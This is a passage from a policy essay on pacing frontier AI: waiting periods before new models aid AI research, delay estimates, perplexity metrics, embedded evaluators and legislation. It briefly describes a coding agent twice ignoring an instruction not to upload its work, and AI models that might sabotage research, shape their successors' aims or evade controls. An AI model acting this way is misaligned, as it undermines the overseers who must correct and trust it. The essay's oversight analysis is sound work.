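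ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, includes this extra human work in a model of AI research. The model distinguishes between judging whether a small experiment will work at full scale and judging whether its measured result has any real value. AI can practise the easier task because a larger experiment provides an answer. Deciding what has real value is harder to practise, since the available measurements can be misleading. If AI improves slowly at that task, the model predicts AI better than top experts in February 2029, before any pacing. If AI improves as quickly at both, the date moves to June 2027.

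If that distinction is right, human approval would be most useful for deciding whether a result matters, which is where AI judgement is weakest. It would also slow research less there, because AI would still need people's help with those decisions. But if AI became better than people at them too, each approval would slow research more, and reviewers would be less able to spot mistakes.

An outside examiner could test the process by asking the company to include some deliberately flawed proposals among those its researchers review. If the researchers approved nearly all of the flawed ones, their signatures would be little evidence of careful review. The flawed proposals would have to be harmless if someone acted on them, and realistic enough that a reviewer couldn't reject them without reading them.

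### Fourteen days or ninety?

In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve future ones. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend it substantially.

He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which nobody directs or understands the work, and he thinks AI may soon be capable of it. Ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, would continue. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his comparison to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

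Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company has committed not to use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff may use the model for safety and security research during that time, once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). Anthropic may later lengthen the wait (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

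The wait would delay development most if research on each model could not begin without the previous model's help, because every wait would then add its full length to the schedule. The table shows how much longer a company would take to produce the models it now produces in a year.

| A new model every | Models a year without waits | Added by 14-day waits | Added by 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
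| Two months | 6 | 84 days (23 percent) | 540 days (148 percent) |
| Four months | 3 | 42 days (12 percent) | 270 days (74 percent) |
| Six months | 2 | 28 days (8 percent) | 180 days (49 percent) |

The waits matter much more when models arrive quickly. With a new model every two months, a 90-day wait for each one would stretch a year's worth of models to about two and a half years. A 14-day wait would still do little to slow a rapid takeoff. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even with no overlap, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. He compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

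Researchers would keep using an older model during the wait. If a new model arrived every four months, they would use the previous one for another 14 or 90 days. If a new model arrived every two months and the wait was 90 days, the previous model would be off limits for another month when the new one was finished, so researchers would have to use the one before that.

How much the wait slows progress then depends on how much better the new model is. Take the earlier example in which the acceleration factor starts at 2 and doubles every year, and suppose the factor depends on the newest model that researchers may use. Progress that would otherwise take a year would take about a week longer with a 14-day wait, and about seven weeks longer with a 90-day wait. How often new models appeared would make little difference, because each one would reach researchers 14 or 90 days late.

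More detailed estimates, all from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, are somewhat higher because slower research also delays later AI models. The first three rows below are Lifland's median estimates, and the last two come from Gould and Bostock.

| Policy | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
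| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The two sets of results share a model, so a mistake in it would affect both. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal, however, covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so companies might avoid it through a series of modest upgrades.

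All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing could provide. In Gould and Bostock's result for a 60-day wait, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. If this ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of about six months. Westover proposes a six-month wait as a temporary measure, while Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

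Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. His estimate comes from the AI Futures model, which he thinks slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept improving methods on a small scale, so much of the work on the next model continued.

A wait would also be little burden to a company if it overlapped with work the company had to do anyway. If staff needed two weeks to test a model before trusting it with internal systems, a 14-day rule would add no delay. The same would be true if the company were waiting for chips, or if a chip shortage meant that a model that was better at research couldn't run many more experiments. But in these cases the rule wouldn't slow AI progress either.

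Waiting before using a new model in AI research could still make the work safer. The model might try to sabotage research or make its successor share its aims, and waiting gives people time to look for signs of this first. Fourteen days of thorough testing could be more useful for this than 90 days in which nobody studied the model. Larger or less familiar models would probably need more time.

The rule also needs a clear starting point. A company could keep training a model a little and claim that it wasn't finished, or use it to generate training data for a smaller model that staff could use immediately. Anthropic's rule also binds only Anthropic, so if the company released a model to customers on the first day, a rival could use it for research that Anthropic's own staff weren't yet allowed to do. A law would have to cover partly trained models, copies and rivals' use.

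### What an outsider could measure

Any rule about automation needs a way to tell how much of the research AI is doing. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants companies to report regularly to the government on how much of the research process they have automated, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*.

A report like this could show how researchers divide their time between doing the work and overseeing AI, how much of the research budget goes to compute rather than salaries, and what share of code changes nobody reads. It could also record how often AI systems evade their controls. None of these figures would be enough alone. A company could make human involvement look high by having someone click "approve" on everything, though an examiner might notice if each approval took only four seconds.

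OpenAI's proposed measure for pacing, perplexity, applies to base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no further training to follow instructions or solve problems. To calculate a model's perplexity, testers give it a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

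A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing at random among ten equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and puts successive base models on one scale, but companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. If one model splits a text into twice as many tokens as another, it can have a perplexity of 3 where the other has 9, even though both predict the whole text equally well. Measuring prediction per character would solve this. The text would also have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it better than it predicts new text.

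A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. A regulator who tracked only base models could have missed most of the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. Perplexity would therefore be more useful for checking the size and quality of pretraining runs than for limiting the speed of AI progress as a whole.

Even a good measurement doesn't determine what the limit should be. Mowshowitz writes that the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks keeping people in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

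### An examiner in the office

Several of these checks need someone inside the company. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", who would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic promised to give evaluators access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and to let them publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work. OpenAI has also announced that it will admit evaluators, though thezvi describes this only as "at least some form of" the idea.

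Evaluators have so far had less access than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. Mowshowitz writes that it is useful for companies to let evaluators in, but that they are withholding some access to protect their intellectual property. In METR's study at Anthropic, the assessors saw internal records that no outsider had seen, but Anthropic removed more than half of the most informative evidence from the public report. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, which an auditor would need to know to enforce a compute cap.

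Evaluators could check a 14-day wait fairly easily if they could see which model each research job used. Software that blocked the new model from all but approved projects would be better still. Tech Trenches points out that a written rule can be ignored, and describes first-hand how a coding agent twice ignored an instruction in capital letters not to upload its work. A company's staff are more accountable than an agent, but they are under pressure to get ahead.

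The exemption for safety research would take more effort to check. Suppose 2 percent of the jobs that a company calls safety research are really capability research. An evaluator who read 150 jobs chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. She would still have to recognise it as capability research, and some projects serve both purposes. She would also need the right to choose the jobs herself.

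Evaluators cannot easily find a secret project in a building they don't know about. To find one, a government would need records from chip sellers, cloud companies and power suppliers, as well as protection for employees who report a violation. Checking foreign companies would be harder still, because their governments might refuse to provide the records or protect the employees.

### Building the brake before using it

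Fist and Khan recommend low-regret steps, which would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Such steps include logging compute, securing model weights, training evaluators and agreeing on how to measure automation. Each would make it easier to slow AI development later without slowing it much now.

Larsen and Dean make a similar argument for their compute disclosures. They say the disclosures would help nearly every form of pacing, because without them a company could follow the rule on some chips and break it on others. If companies had already built and tested the disclosure system, a government could introduce a limit more quickly and would know which figures to trust. A government that waited for an emergency would have to rely on the companies' word for the first few months, which could be a large part of the time available.

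These steps still have drawbacks. Logs of every experiment would be valuable to a thief, and an evaluator might carry ideas from one company to another. Being able to slow AI development could also make governments more willing to do so, which opponents may see as a reason not to develop that ability. But better security would be worthwhile even if nobody ever slowed AI development.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a small step in this direction. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. These measures could expose a company that broke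 its own rules, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

Amodei wants a federal law to go further. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the duty to assess risks would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. Companies would have to let government agencies or licensed outsiders test their models. He also wants to keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they comply with the law, and to let states adopt stricter rules in most areas.

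His essay offers principles for such a law but doesn't propose a bill. The three bills it supports by name (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) are meant to restrain China, according to thezvi. They could protect an American lead but wouldn't make an American company use any of that lead to slow down.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled in Washington. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a law but doesn't guarantee one. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 House Democrats in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

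Wiblin therefore expects narrower measures to have a better chance. He thinks both parties might support whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and stronger controls on chip exports. Congress could also require companies to secure their model weights before training more powerful models. This would be a security law, but it would also force any company that couldn't meet the standard to pause.

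### Who controls the brake?

Any agency that can stop an AI company has great power over a technology that governments want to use. Brivael Le Pogam calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI behave well, but not how to do the same for officials. A government could favour a friendly company, punish a critic, or demand special access to a model in return for approval.

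Some rules leave less room for this than others. A compute limit or a fixed waiting period can apply equally to every frontier developer, while a decision that one model is "safe enough" depends heavily on who makes it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred limit on risk would be especially vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials. Amodei's waiting period would lose some of its advantage if the agency could lengthen it for one company and not another. He says decisions to block a model should follow a clearly defined process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret, and decisions to extend the waiting period could follow one too.

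Companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Mowshowitz worries that any company could game a risk report if it wanted to. He says Anthropic already wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's law, SB 53, alongside the policy it uses itself. Large developers can afford lawyers, auditors and complicated logging systems that a small competitor may struggle to pay for. Limiting the strictest duties to companies with very large amounts of compute would reduce this problem, but a small company might then reach a dangerous capability with fewer checks.

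Slowing releases could concentrate power by giving a company's leaders sole use of a new model for longer. A rule that moves compute from research to customers has the opposite effect, because more people can use existing models while the company develops new ones more slowly. Westover also warns that people may underestimate what AI can do if the rules discourage companies from releasing models or testing them realistically.

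Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a company's training methods in full could help its rivals go faster. But an agency could publish the length of each waiting period, the reason for any extension and whether evaluators got the access they asked for. Outsiders could then check for favouritism without learning how to build the model.
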